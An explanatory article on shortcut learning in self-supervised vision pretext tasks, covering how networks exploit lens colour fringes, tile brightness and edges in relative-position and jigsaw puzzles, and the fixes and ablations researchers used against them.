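# Shortcuts in self-supervised pretext tasks, and what they show about proxy objectives

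## Pretext tasks, proxy objectives and shortcuts

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. A computer program alters or cuts up each example and records what it did, and the network is trained to predict this, with the record as the correct answer. Researchers call this a pretext task because they set it for what the network learns by solving it. In computer vision, they hoped that a network trained to reorder the shuffled tiles of a photograph would also learn to recognise dogs, wheels and faces. But networks have repeatedly solved these puzzles with other cues, called shortcuts, such as watermarks, traces of image compression, or the colour fringes that a camera lens leaves at edges.

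A pretext task is a simple case of a proxy objective, a quantity that training optimises in place of something the designers want but cannot score directly. Another is the score from a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences to rate a language model's answers. Vision pretext tasks are older, and they are easier to analyse because a researcher can remove one suspected cue from the images, train again and measure the difference.

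### Labels made from the data

Supervised learning, the usual alternative, needs a human label for every training example. ImageNet, the dataset behind most of the early work, holds about 1.3 million photographs that people had to sort into 1,000 categories. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, argued that annotation was too expensive to extend to the hundreds of billions of images on the internet. Some fields also need expert labellers. Gui, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning*, give the example of mammograms, which hospitals produce routinely but only radiologists can mark up. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, later argued that human labels are also too specialised, so a network trained on them learns representations that transfer poorly to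 the growing range of other uses.

Without labels, though, it is unclear what training should optimise. Doersch and colleagues asked how to write an objective that captures objects when none of them is labelled. Research on text offered a partial answer. Models that predict the words surrounding a given word learn a list of numbers for each word, and those lists proved useful for other purposes, such as judging which words have similar meanings. Copying this approach directly, by predicting an image's missing pixels, was difficult because one kind of object can produce a huge variety of pixels. The solution was to ask a multiple-choice question about the image instead.

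The procedure has two stages. In the first, researchers train the network on the pretext task. They then keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers (its representation), and discard the layers that produced the answer to the pretext task. In the second stage, they attach new layers and train them with human labels on a downstream task, the one they want the representation for. This is usually object detection or image classification. The second stage is a transfer test when its purpose is to find out how good the encoder is.

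### Relative position, jigsaw and rotation

In the relative-position task of Doersch and colleagues, the network receives two square patches from one photograph and predicts where the second lies relative to the first, choosing from the eight surrounding positions. Random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. Their network reached 38.4% on photographs it had not trained on, and people do about as well.

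Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut part of a photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the nine tiles. Nine tiles can be arranged in 362,880 orders, so they chose a fixed list of at most 1,000 and trained a network to identify which of these orders had been used.

The rotation task is simpler still. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, turned each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the angle. People mostly photograph things upright, so the angle is usually clear, except when the picture shows only round objects.

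All three groups intended the network to solve its puzzle by recognising objects and their parts, and working out from them where a patch belongs or which way is up. Gidaris and colleagues called it "essentially impossible" to predict rotations well otherwise. There is good evidence that features learned for recognising objects help with jigsaws. Noroozi and Favaro took AlexNet, a standard image network of the time, already trained on ImageNet's human labels. They locked its first four convolutional layers and retrained only the later layers on jigsaws. It solved 83% of them, against 88% for the best network they trained on the task. But the designers needed the converse to be true, that learning to solve jigsaws produces features for recognising objects, and the experiment does not show this.

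By 2026, these tasks had mostly fallen out of use. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from handcrafted puzzles to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar representations to different images. It was followed by self-distillation, in which an encoder learns to match the output of a slowly changing average of itself, and masked prediction, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on Meta's seven-billion-parameter encoder, lists the old puzzles among "early attempts". A few have returned as parts of other training methods. *Learning to Perceive "Where"* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a relative-position task to modern methods as an extra loss. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li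 and colleagues, 2026) uses jigsaws, rotations and five other kinds of alteration to build about 270,000 training examples for models that generate images as steps in their reasoning. Training on these examples raised accuracy by 6.49 points on average across three benchmarks.

### What the pretext loss measures

Training lowers a number called the loss. For a pretext task it is an average over training examples:

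$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an altered image, $y_i$ is the label the program recorded for it, and $F_\theta$ is the network, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The function $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to $y_i$. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Minderer, Bachem and colleagues, 2020) uses a sum where Gidaris and colleagues use an average, but the same weights minimise both.

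When a photograph of a dog is turned on its side, $x_i$ is a grid of pixels and $y_i$ is "90 degrees". No term in the formula refers to dogs, objects or any downstream task. Two networks that give the same probabilities for the four angles have the same loss, whatever they base those probabilities on.

An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that some small mark on the photographs indicates the correct rotation 95% of the time, while knowledge of objects indicates it 80% of the time. Suppose also that the errors of each spread evenly over the three wrong angles and are independent of the errors of the other. A network that uses object knowledge alone, and gives probabilities that match its real success rate, has a loss of

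$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{3} \approx 0.72.$$

The same sum for the mark comes to 0.25.

| What the network uses | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 25% | 1.39 |
| Object knowledge | 80% | 0.72 |
| The mark | 95% | 0.25 |
| Both | 95% | 0.17 |

If the network can learn only one of the two, training favours the mark. A large network can learn both, but the last row shows that it has much less to gain from learning about objects once it reads the mark. Learning about objects cuts the loss by 0.67 when the network starts from nothing, but by only 0.09 when it already reads the mark. Accuracy does not change at all, because the mark is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. Anyone who judged these networks by their score on the pretext task would rank the one that reads only the mark well above the one that knows only about objects.

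The example leaves out how hard each feature is to learn, and differences in difficulty usually make the problem worse. Minderer and colleagues describe neural networks as biased towards the simplest features that solve the task. A mark in a corner is simpler than a dog because it is a small fixed pattern, while dogs vary in breed, pose and lighting. The network can therefore learn the simpler cue first even when it is less reliable, and the longer the network relies on that cue, the less loss remains for other features to reduce.

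### Transfer tests

Researchers cannot tell from the pretext loss whether an encoder has learned about objects, so they have to test it on a downstream task. Early papers most often used object detection on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects of 20 classes. To fine-tune a detector, researchers start it from the pretrained encoder's weights and train it on the labelled photographs, updating the encoder's weights as well.

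The score is mean average precision, or mAP. A detector outputs boxes, each with a class and a degree of confidence. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a true box of the same class, which usually means that the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. For each class, the scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes, with 100% for a perfect detector.

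On this test, the network of Doersch and colleagues scored 39.8% when trained on the Pascal photographs alone and 46.3% after pretraining on relative position. A similar network pretrained on ImageNet's human labels scored 54.2%, so the pretext task closed a little under half of the gap. Such scores are comparable only within one set-up. When the same researchers changed the detection software and rescaled the weights before fine-tuning, relative-position pretraining scored 51.1% and a baseline without it scored 45.6%, almost matching the pretrained network's earlier score. The 53.2% that Noroozi and Favaro report for jigsaws and the 54.4% that Gidaris and colleagues report for rotation should therefore not be compared directly with the original 46.3%.

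Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of a pretext task because it changes the encoder, so training on the downstream labels can make up for some of what the pretext task failed to teach. A stricter test freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its representation. This classifier is a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The score is its accuracy. Minderer and colleagues use this test with ImageNet's object categories and with Places205, a dataset of scenes. The test measures how much a linear classifier can extract from the representation, and may miss information that a more complicated classifier could use.

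Noroozi and Favaro ran an intermediate version on ImageNet, in which they locked the convolutional layers and retrained several layers above them. Jigsaw features gave 34.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for an AlexNet with every layer trained on the labels. Locked layers with random weights gave 12.0%. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so much of a respectable-looking score can come from the retrained layers.

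A low transfer score is also ambiguous. It does not prove on its own that the network used a shortcut, because some specialisation in the pretext task is to be expected however the network solves it. When Noroozi and Favaro unlocked only the last convolutional layer, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 45.3%, and they concluded that this layer had begun to specialise in jigsaws. Gidaris and colleagues found a larger drop in a rotation network with four blocks of layers, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. A small classifier reached 89.06% on the output of the second block but only 61.73% on that of the fourth. Removing the suspected cue and checking whether transfer improves is a more telling experiment.

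### Two definitions of a shortcut

Noroozi and Favaro define a shortcut as a solution that relies on information useful for the puzzle but not for the downstream task, such as object detection. The definition is practical because anyone with a particular downstream task in mind can test a cue against it. But whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on that task. A watermark, for example, can help find stolen photographs but doesn't help tell dogs from cats.

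Minderer and colleagues object for this reason. Pretraining is meant to produce an encoder for tasks that its makers do not yet know, and one could invent a downstream task that depends on any given cue. They therefore define shortcuts by the pretext task alone, as easily learned features that predict the pretext label and allow the network to stop learning once it has found them. In their example, the eyes of dogs offer an easy solution to the pretext task but are also useful for recognising dogs. Removing every shortcut from the images therefore risks discarding useful features, so they aim for representations that contain both the shortcut features and the harder ones.

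The definitions also disagree in the other direction. A cue that takes a network a long time to learn, and that helps with nothing downstream, is a shortcut for Noroozi and Favaro but not for Minderer and colleagues. Neither definition mentions the designers' intentions, although people call a solution a cheat because it violates them. A third definition includes them by calling a shortcut an easily learned cue that predicts the training label without the intended solution. This definition also works for proxy objectives outside vision, where there may be no separate downstream task to consult, but intentions are vague. Gidaris and colleagues published maps showing that their rotation network responded most strongly to eyes, noses, tails and heads, and took this as a sign of success. A network that found eyes and ignored the rest of the animal would satisfy part of their intention, but it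 is hard to say how much. Colour fringes from a lens are clearly a shortcut under this definition, because the designers of a puzzle about the parts of objects did not intend networks to solve it using properties of the camera.

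## Relative patch position and the colour fringes of camera lenses

Colour fringes first caused trouble in the relative-position task, the earliest of the three puzzles. Doersch and colleagues, who designed the task, expected shortcuts and took precautions against several, but they noticed this one only when the trained network gave some odd results.

Doersch and colleagues chose their task partly to avoid shortcuts. A more direct copy of the methods used for text would train a network to tell real photographs from ones in which a patch had been replaced with a patch from another photograph. They argued that this would be trivial, because the inserted patch would usually differ in lighting and overall colour. In their task both patches come from the same photograph, so lighting and colour are much the same whichever of the eight answers is correct.

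### The network and the expected shortcuts

Doersch and colleagues trained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels. They resized each photograph to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels in total, then took 96-by-96-pixel patches from a grid with 48-pixel gaps, so the centres of neighbouring patches were 144 pixels apart.

The network has two branches modelled on AlexNet, which share their weights and each receive one patch. Their outputs are combined only near the end, where two layers receive input from both patches and a final layer gives a probability for each of the eight positions. The designers expected this arrangement to make the branches do most of the recognition of each patch's contents, which they wanted because they meant to keep a single branch as the encoder.

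The researchers expected shortcuts at the borders of the patches. If two patches touch, a network can match the edges and textures that run from one into the other, such as the rail of a fence, without recognising the fence. The 48-pixel gap between patches interrupts most of these patterns. Long straight lines can still cross it, so the researchers shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction. This jitter misaligns the two ends of a line. They also shrank some patches to as few as 100 pixels in total and then enlarged them again, to make the network robust to coarse images.

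### Why a colour fringe reveals position

To see what the network had learned, Doersch and colleagues computed the representations of randomly chosen patches and searched for other patches with similar ones. If training had worked, the matches for a car wheel would be other car wheels. In early experiments, however, the matches for some patches came from the same part of the frame and had similar colour fringes, regardless of what they showed.

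These fringes come from chromatic aberration. Glass bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, so a simple lens focuses each colour at a slightly different distance and magnifies it by a slightly different amount. The difference in magnification is the part that matters here. Johnson and Farid, in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Chromatic Aberration*, use it to detect doctored photographs, and describe it as roughly an expansion or contraction of the colour channels relative to one another. (A digital photograph has three channels, which record red, green and blue light.)

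Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, explain that a common correction uses a pair of lens elements to align two colours, such as red and blue. Green often remains slightly smaller than the other two, shrunk towards the centre of the picture. Where a bright object meets a dark background, this leaves a thin green line on one side and a thin magenta line (red and blue without green) on the other.

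The shift is zero at the centre and grows with distance from it. Suppose a lens magnifies green 0.5% less than red and blue, which is exaggerated to keep the numbers simple. In a patch 200 pixels to the left of the centre, green is 0.5% of 200 pixels, or 1 pixel, too far to the right. In a second patch at the same height but only 56 pixels to the left of the centre, green is 0.28 pixels too far to the right. The shifts differ by 0.72 pixels, and dividing by 0.5% gives 144 pixels, exactly one step of the grid. This identifies the second patch as the right-hand neighbour of the first without using what either patch shows.

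The general case takes one line of algebra. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the positions of the patches, $c$ for the centre of the lens's image, and $\varepsilon$ for the fraction by which green is too small. The shift of green in patch $i$ is $d_i = -\varepsilon(p_i - c)$, and so

$$d_1 - d_2 = \varepsilon\,(p_2 - p_1).$$

The difference between the two shifts points from the first patch to the second. The strength of the aberration changes the length of this difference but not its direction, and the eight possible answers differ only in direction. The difference also doesn't depend on the centre $c$, so the cue survives even if cropping has moved the centre of the lens away from the centre of the picture. Doersch and colleagues describe the shortcut as finding each patch's absolute location on the lens, after which the relative location is trivial. By this algebra, a network could use the difference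 between the shifts without finding either patch's absolute location.

The earlier precautions do not remove this cue. It lies inside each patch, so a gap between patches does not affect it, and in the example a jitter of 7 pixels changes the shift by only 0.035 pixels. The design of the network may even have made the problem worse. Because the branches meet so late, each has to include information about the fringes in its representation of a single patch, which is the representation the researchers wanted to keep.

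### Predicting coordinates from a single patch

To confirm the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch within its photograph. If patches carried no information about their position, the best strategy would be to guess the centre every time, which gives a typical error of .371 (the coordinates are evidently scaled to the size of the picture). The network was not very accurate overall, but on the best 10% of images its error was .255, or 31% lower. When the researchers suppressed the difference between green and magenta, using the projection described below, the error on the best 10% rose to .321, which removed a little more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre.

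The remaining advantage is harder to interpret, because picking out the best tenth of images after the fact also selects for luck, and fringes are not the only clue to where a patch came from. The sky, for example, is usually at the top. Another experiment by Doersch and colleagues gives better evidence that some of the cue survived. They used the representation to find recurring objects in unlabelled photographs, and the results were somewhat better when they first converted the patches to greyscale. With colour, a few groups of meaningless texture ranked highly, even though the researchers had already suppressed the green-magenta difference. They suspected that chromatic aberration was the cause.

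Van Hoorick and Vondrick later studied the position cue as a way to detect cropped photographs. They collected about 700,000 photographs from Flickr, divided each into a four-by-four grid, and trained a network to predict which of the 16 cells a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When they removed the colour from the test photographs, accuracy fell to 15%. Colour therefore accounts for a good part of the network's success, but less than half. A network trained on greyscale photographs might do better than 15%, because it would not have learned to rely on colour.

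Van Hoorick and Vondrick also manipulated the fringes directly. When they shrank the green channel of the test photographs slightly before cutting out the patches, the network became more accurate. Enlarging the red or blue channel had the same effect, as expected, because only the relative size of the channels matters. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the fringes than its drop in accuracy on greyscale photographs, because converting to greyscale removes all colour information. Exaggerating the darkening towards the corners of the photographs also improved accuracy. To explain the rest of the network's accuracy, they point to photographers' habits of holding the camera level and putting the subject in the middle.

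The chromatic aberration that provides this cue varies between devices, and many expensive lenses and photo-processing programs correct it almost completely. It is also visible only at edges. Van Hoorick and Vondrick's network was most confident, and usually more accurate, on patches with a lot of fine detail, and least confident on smooth or blurred ones.

### Colour dropping and projection

Doersch and colleagues tried two ways of removing the fringes. One, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with noise that varies about a hundredth as much as the remaining channel. A fringe is a displacement of one channel relative to another, so it cannot be detected from a single channel.

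Projection is more selective. It removes the difference between green and magenta from every pixel and leaves the other colour differences alone. A pixel is a list of three numbers for red, green and blue, and the direction from magenta to green is $a = [-1, 2, -1]$. The program multiplies each pixel by the matrix

$$B = I - \frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{aa^{\mathsf T}} = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1\\ 2 & 2 & 2\\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

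where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a pixel unchanged and $aa^{\mathsf T} = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6$. The fraction picks out the part of a colour that lies along $a$, and $B$ subtracts it.

For a pure green pixel, (0, 255, 0), only the middle column of the matrix matters. Each of the three results is 2/6 of 255, so the pixel becomes (85, 85, 85), a dark grey. Pure magenta, (255, 0, 255), becomes (170, 170, 170), a lighter grey. A green or magenta fringe therefore turns into a thin grey line, much like ordinary blur at an object's edge. But $B$ leaves differences between red and blue unchanged, so if a lens also separates those two colours, that part of the fringe remains. This may be one reason why the fix was incomplete.

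The two methods did about equally well in the transfer test. Colour dropping gave the detection score of 46.3% mentioned earlier, and projection gave 45.7%, both well above the 39.8% without pretraining. The comparison does not include relative-position training on unaltered colours, so it shows that the task is useful once a fix is in place, but not how much the shortcut would have lowered the score.

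Accuracy on the pretext task does not show whether the network has learned about objects either. Doersch and colleagues measured it again using only patches from inside the boxes annotators had drawn around large, fully visible objects. If the network relied mainly on the parts of objects, its accuracy should have risen sharply, but it rose only from 38.4% to 39.2%. For cars alone it was 45.6%. They concluded that the network was almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of the scene as to objects.

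### Chroma blurring and the cost of the shortcut

Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, came closer to measuring the harm done by colour dropping. They objected that it discards too much information, because a network that never receives two channels of a patch together cannot learn which colours occur side by side, and such patterns matter for many downstream tasks. They wanted to remove the fringes and keep the colours.

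Their method, chroma blurring, relies on the fringes being narrow. They convert each image to Lab, which stores lightness in one channel and hue and its intensity in two others, *a* and *b*. They leave the lightness channel alone, replace each *a* and *b* value with the average over a 13-by-13 square of pixels around it, and convert the image back to red, green and blue. A fringe a pixel or so wide disappears into the colours around it, while a larger area, such as a red wing, keeps its colour. People often cannot tell a treated image from the original, because the lightness channel keeps the outlines sharp and human vision is poor at fine detail in colour. However, some colours fade, and very strong ones bleed into their surroundings.

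Mundhenk and colleagues ran their main comparisons on two image collections that require fine distinctions, one of 200 bird species and one of car models. They chose these partly to avoid tuning their methods on the standard benchmarks. The birds were also useful for testing the side effects of a colour fix, because birdwatchers identify species partly by colour pattern. The researchers pretrained a version of AlexNet on patch arrangements, fine-tuned it to classify the birds and cars, and averaged three runs for each condition.

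In their step-by-step comparison, adding chroma blurring raised the average accuracy for birds and cars from 71.09% to 72.55%. This gain of about 1.5 points might come from keeping the colours rather than from anything to do with fringes, because the starting point copied the original method, including colour dropping. An appendix adds the condition needed to separate the two explanations, a network trained on unaltered colours.

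| Colour treatment | Birds | Cars | Average | Average with their other changes to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.04% | 80.21% | 72.62% | 75.96% |
| Colour dropping | 62.36% | 79.70% | 71.03% | 74.33% |
| Chroma blurring | 65.17% | 80.95% | 73.06% | 76.00% |

Colour dropping did worse than leaving the colours unaltered. It lowered the score by 2.7 points on birds, which is easy to understand, and by half a point on cars, which Mundhenk and colleagues found puzzling. Chroma blurring beat unaltered colours by only 0.44 points, and by 0.04 points once the researchers had added further patches, rotations and other changes. For comparison, the original version of the task, with colour dropping, had raised the average by more than 13 points over a network with no pretraining.

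On this evidence, the shortcut did little harm, and the first remedy for it did more harm. But the researchers report no spread for their averages, and the 0.44-point difference is small enough to be partly chance. Chroma blurring also removes some useful colour detail, so the benefit of removing the fringes may be larger than the net gain. The researchers also fine-tuned the encoder, which may have hidden some of the damage.

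The effect is small, probably because the fringes solve the puzzle for only some of the photographs. The invented mark in the earlier calculation gave the right answer 95% of the time, which left little loss for anything else to reduce. The fringes are strong in only a minority of images and absent from any patch without sharp edges, so most of the loss remains and the network still has to learn something else to reduce it.

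Mundhenk and colleagues doubted that jitter, which shifts each patch separately, prevents a convolutional network from matching lines, since such a network can recognise a pattern wherever it appears in a patch. They also noted that if one patch shows an animal's head and another its feet, random shifts obscure the distance between them, and with it the size of the animal. In the same experiments, average accuracy rose by about half a point when they shifted all the patches of an example by the same amount in the same direction. They were also unsure that line matching was harmful, because it might help a network form its simplest features.

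### Other tests of removing colour

*Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning* (Doersch and Zisserman, 2017) put colour dropping to a stricter test by training a much deeper network, ResNet-101, on relative position. It compared colour dropping with greyscale images, in which all three channels are identical and no fringe is visible. With the encoder frozen and a linear classifier on top, the correct ImageNet category was among the classifier's five best guesses 62.33% of the time after greyscale pretraining and 59.21% after colour dropping. After fine-tuning for detection on Pascal, colour dropping scored slightly higher, at 66.75% compared with 66.15% for greyscale.

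Both treatments remove most of the colour from the training images, so a lack of colour cannot be the only reason for the 3-point loss in the frozen test. Doersch and Zisserman attribute the loss to the noise that fills the dropped channels. An encoder trained on such patches first receives ordinary images in the transfer test, and if it is frozen it cannot adapt to them. This supports the suspicion that fine-tuning hides some effects of pretraining, including the effects of a fix. Neither version used unaltered colours, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the fringes themselves.

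Training one network on several pretext tasks at once raised a further problem. Patches with two channels of noise look unlike the images in any other task, so the network could recognise which task it was working on and represent only the information relevant to that one, although the tasks were combined to obtain features that serve them all. The noise used to prevent one shortcut could therefore create another. When the relative-position patches were switched to greyscale, to match the input of a task in which the network predicts an image's colours, the combined network's frozen score rose from 66.64% to 68.08%. Its detection score fell slightly, from 68.75% to 68.26%.

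Fringes can also provide a shortcut in tasks that do not involve predicting position. Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017), in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, trained a network to make the counts of things in an image's tiles add up to the count for the whole image. The network could distinguish a tile from a shrunken copy of the whole photograph by its fringes, which run diagonally in a tile but radiate from the centre in the whole. They therefore cropped each photograph to its central region, where the fringes are weakest, and trained on a mixture of 67% greyscale and 33% colour images. The mixture improved transfer, though they did not consider the problem completely solved. Removing colour from all the images made transfer worse.

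Mundhenk and colleagues also tried leaving the fringes in the images and changing the task so that the network could not solve it from fringes alone. They turned some photographs upside down and trained the network to identify both the arrangement of the patches and whether the photograph was inverted. Fringes form the same pattern in every direction around the centre, so turning the photograph does not change them. They can show where a patch lies in the frame, but not whether the scene is the right way up. A network that relied on fringes alone would be wrong about the orientation half the time, or three-quarters of the time if the researchers used all four quarter-turns.

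This change raised the average for birds and cars from 75.04% to 76.56%. Rotating the photographs without asking about their orientation had no effect on the average. Recognising which way up things are may itself teach useful features, so the gain need not come from the fringes. But Mundhenk and colleagues think the rotations are probably why chroma blurring added almost nothing in the last column of the table. They also inspected the filters in the first layer, the small patterns the network responds to first. Filters sensitive to the fringes still appeared in networks trained with rotations and unaltered colours, but not in those trained on chroma-blurred images. The two kinds of network performed almost equally well in the transfer test, with average accuracies of 75.96% and 76.00%.

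## Jigsaw puzzles and the brightness and edges of tiles

A jigsaw puzzle gives a network nine tiles to compare instead of two patches, which creates more ways to solve the task without recognising anything. Noroozi and Favaro identified four such shortcuts and devised a fix for each. They also retrained the network with individual fixes removed, and reported how well it solved puzzles and how well its encoder transferred to object detection. Doersch and colleagues had not made this comparison for colour fringes.

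### Examining each tile alone

A simple way to feed a puzzle to a network is to stack the nine tiles into one input with 27 colour channels, three per tile. The filters in the first layer would respond to all nine tiles at once. Noroozi and Favaro rejected this design because they expected the network to rely on similar textures and patterns near the borders of tiles. People also use these cues in real jigsaws, and can do so without knowing what the picture shows.

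Their context-free network extends the two-branch design of Doersch and colleagues to nine branches, one for each tile. Only the last few layers combine the features of all nine tiles and choose an arrangement from the fixed list, so no convolutional filter covers parts of two tiles. A branch can more easily pass on that its tile contains a dog's ear than the detail needed to follow a fence rail into the next tile. To follow the rail, the branch would have to preserve the exact height at which the rail leaves the tile, despite several layers that blur such detail, and the last layers would then have to learn which heights match.

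This makes matching across borders harder but still possible, because the last layers can compare anything the branches preserve. It also does not affect cues within a single tile.

### Four shortcuts and their fixes

The first shortcut depends on how often the network sees each photograph in a new order. If every photograph had only one arrangement throughout training, the network could memorise which place in the shuffled order went with which tile, and would never need to compare tiles. Write $F_i$ for the features of tile $i$ and $L_i$ for its place in the arrangement. The probability of the whole arrangement would then break up into nine separate guesses:

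$$p(L_1,\dots,L_9 \mid F_1,\dots,F_9) = \prod_{i=1}^{9} p(L_i \mid F_i).$$

If each photograph supplied only one puzzle, the features would only have to encode an arbitrary position for each tile. Noroozi and Favaro therefore made many puzzles from each photograph. They trained for 350,000 steps of 256 puzzles each, about 90 million in total, or an average of 69 for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. They also chose arrangements that differed in as many places as possible, so that the same tile had to go in many positions. Neither measure helps against colour fringes, which indicate where a tile lay in the original photograph however the tiles are shuffled.

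Edges that continue from one tile to the next are another strong cue, so the researchers left gaps between tiles. They cropped a square of 225 by 225 pixels from each photograph, divided it into cells of 75 by 75, and took a 64-by-64 tile from a random place in each cell. The gap between neighbouring tiles varies from 0 to 22 pixels and averages 11. This is narrower than in the relative-position task, where the gap was half the width of a patch.

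Neighbouring tiles also tend to have similar brightness and contrast. In a photograph of a field under a bright sky, the top three tiles might have an average brightness of 200, the middle three 140 and the bottom three 80. A network could sort them into rows from these averages alone. To prevent this, Noroozi and Favaro normalised each tile separately, replacing every pixel value $x$ with

$$\frac{x-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

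where $\mu_i$ is the mean of the values in tile $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Every tile then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A gradual change of brightness within a tile survives, so a network could still notice that one side is lighter than the other.

To counter chromatic aberration, Noroozi and Favaro mixed greyscale images with colour ones and added colour jitter. Jitter keeps all three colour channels, unlike colour dropping, but shifts them relative to one another by up to two pixels in each tile. Many colour fringes are about that wide, so the random shifts hide the ones the lens produced.

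### The effect of removing each fix

Noroozi and Favaro removed three of the fixes one at a time. They measured the share of puzzles the network solved and its mAP on Pascal VOC 2007 after fine-tuning for detection.

| Training images | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| All fixes | 88% | 52.6% |
| No colour jitter | 89% | 51.1% |
| No normalisation | 90% | 43.5% |
| No gap | 98% | 47.7% |

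Removing any one of the fixes made the network better at jigsaws and worse at detection. Choosing among the four networks by puzzle accuracy would mean picking the one trained without gaps, which is 4.9 points below the best at detection, and ranking the best detector last. The 98% puzzle accuracy without gaps also shows that separate branches alone did not prevent the network from matching tiles across their borders.

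The rise in puzzle accuracy also does not predict how far the detection score falls. Removing the gap raised accuracy by 10 points and lowered the detection score by 4.9, while removing normalisation raised accuracy by only 2 points but lowered the detection score by 9.1. A researcher watching puzzle accuracy for suspicious jumps would have noticed the missing gap and probably overlooked the missing normalisation, which lowered the detection score more.

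One likely reason is that a shortcut can raise accuracy only on puzzles the network would otherwise get wrong. Continuous edges may let it solve many of these, such as puzzles with several similar tiles of grass. Brightness may mostly help with puzzles the network could also have solved by recognising objects. Brightness would then add little to the score but remove most of the training incentive to learn about objects, as the invented mark did in the earlier calculation for rotated photographs. Noroozi and Favaro did not test this explanation.

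The score of 43.5% is lower than the 45.6% that Doersch and colleagues reported for a detector without relative-position pretraining. The set-ups differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that a network trained on unnormalised tiles may have gained little or nothing from solving the puzzles.

Noroozi and Favaro give no error bars, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between training runs. Chance could plausibly explain the 1.5 points lost without colour jitter, but probably not a drop of 9.1 points. Normalisation may also help for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, since networks often train better when their inputs have a consistent scale.

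The paper's introduction claims that the jigsaw task does not need to handle chromatic aberration. This is hard to reconcile with the colour jitter result, since the same paper lists aberration as a shortcut and reports a lower detection score without jitter, one of its measures against aberration. The claim may be left over from an earlier version, which noted that the method needed neither colour dropping nor channels filled with noise. The ablation does not establish how much aberration matters, partly because it removes only the jitter, and the greyscale images presumably still suppressed some of the colour fringes.

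In a large comparison of pretext tasks, *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019) still took precautions against shortcuts. They left random gaps between tiles, normalised each tile and converted about two-thirds of the tiles to greyscale. Minderer and colleagues took the same precautions, but still raised the jigsaw network's frozen ImageNet score from 37.2% to 40.9% by adding a lens network, a small network trained to alter images so that the puzzle becomes harder. Its alterations suggested to them that matching colours across tile borders was still a major shortcut.

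### How hard the puzzle should be

Noroozi and Favaro concluded that a good self-supervised task is "neither simple nor ambiguous". They tested this by changing the number of arrangements on the list. When the number rose from 10 to 1,000, the share of puzzles the network solved fell from 97% to 71%, but its detection score rose from 49.2% to 53.2%.

Puzzle accuracy and detection again moved in opposite directions, but for a different reason. In the shortcut experiment, the list of arrangements stayed the same, and extra cues made it easier to choose the right one. Here the choice became harder because the list grew from 10 arrangements to 1,000, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from 10% to 0.1%. The fall in puzzle accuracy from 97% to 71% therefore doesn't show that the network had learned less.

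A short list of arrangements lets the network solve the puzzle without using most of the picture. A tile can come from nine places, so with 10 arrangements, working out where one tile belongs almost identifies the answer, and two tiles can be enough. With 1,000 arrangements, three tiles are not always enough, because they can occupy the grid in only 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 ways. The network has to place at least four tiles to solve some of the puzzles, so training favors learning about more of the object.

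This supports the advice to avoid simple tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar result for a four-tile grid, which scored 49.8% with all 24 possible arrangements, compared with 51.8% for the best nine-tile setup.

The number of arrangements is a poor test of ambiguity, because even a long list can consist of arrangements that are easy to tell apart. A puzzle becomes ambiguous when two possible answers differ only in the order of, for example, two tiles of plain blue sky. The earlier version of the paper gives more direct evidence by comparing lists whose arrangements differed from one another in 45%, 67% or 88% of positions on average. The detection scores were 51.0%, 51.2% and 51.8% respectively. The more distinct arrangements did better, as the maxim predicts, but the differences are small and the paper gives no error bars for them either. The results do suggest that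 making a puzzle harder is not useful in itself.

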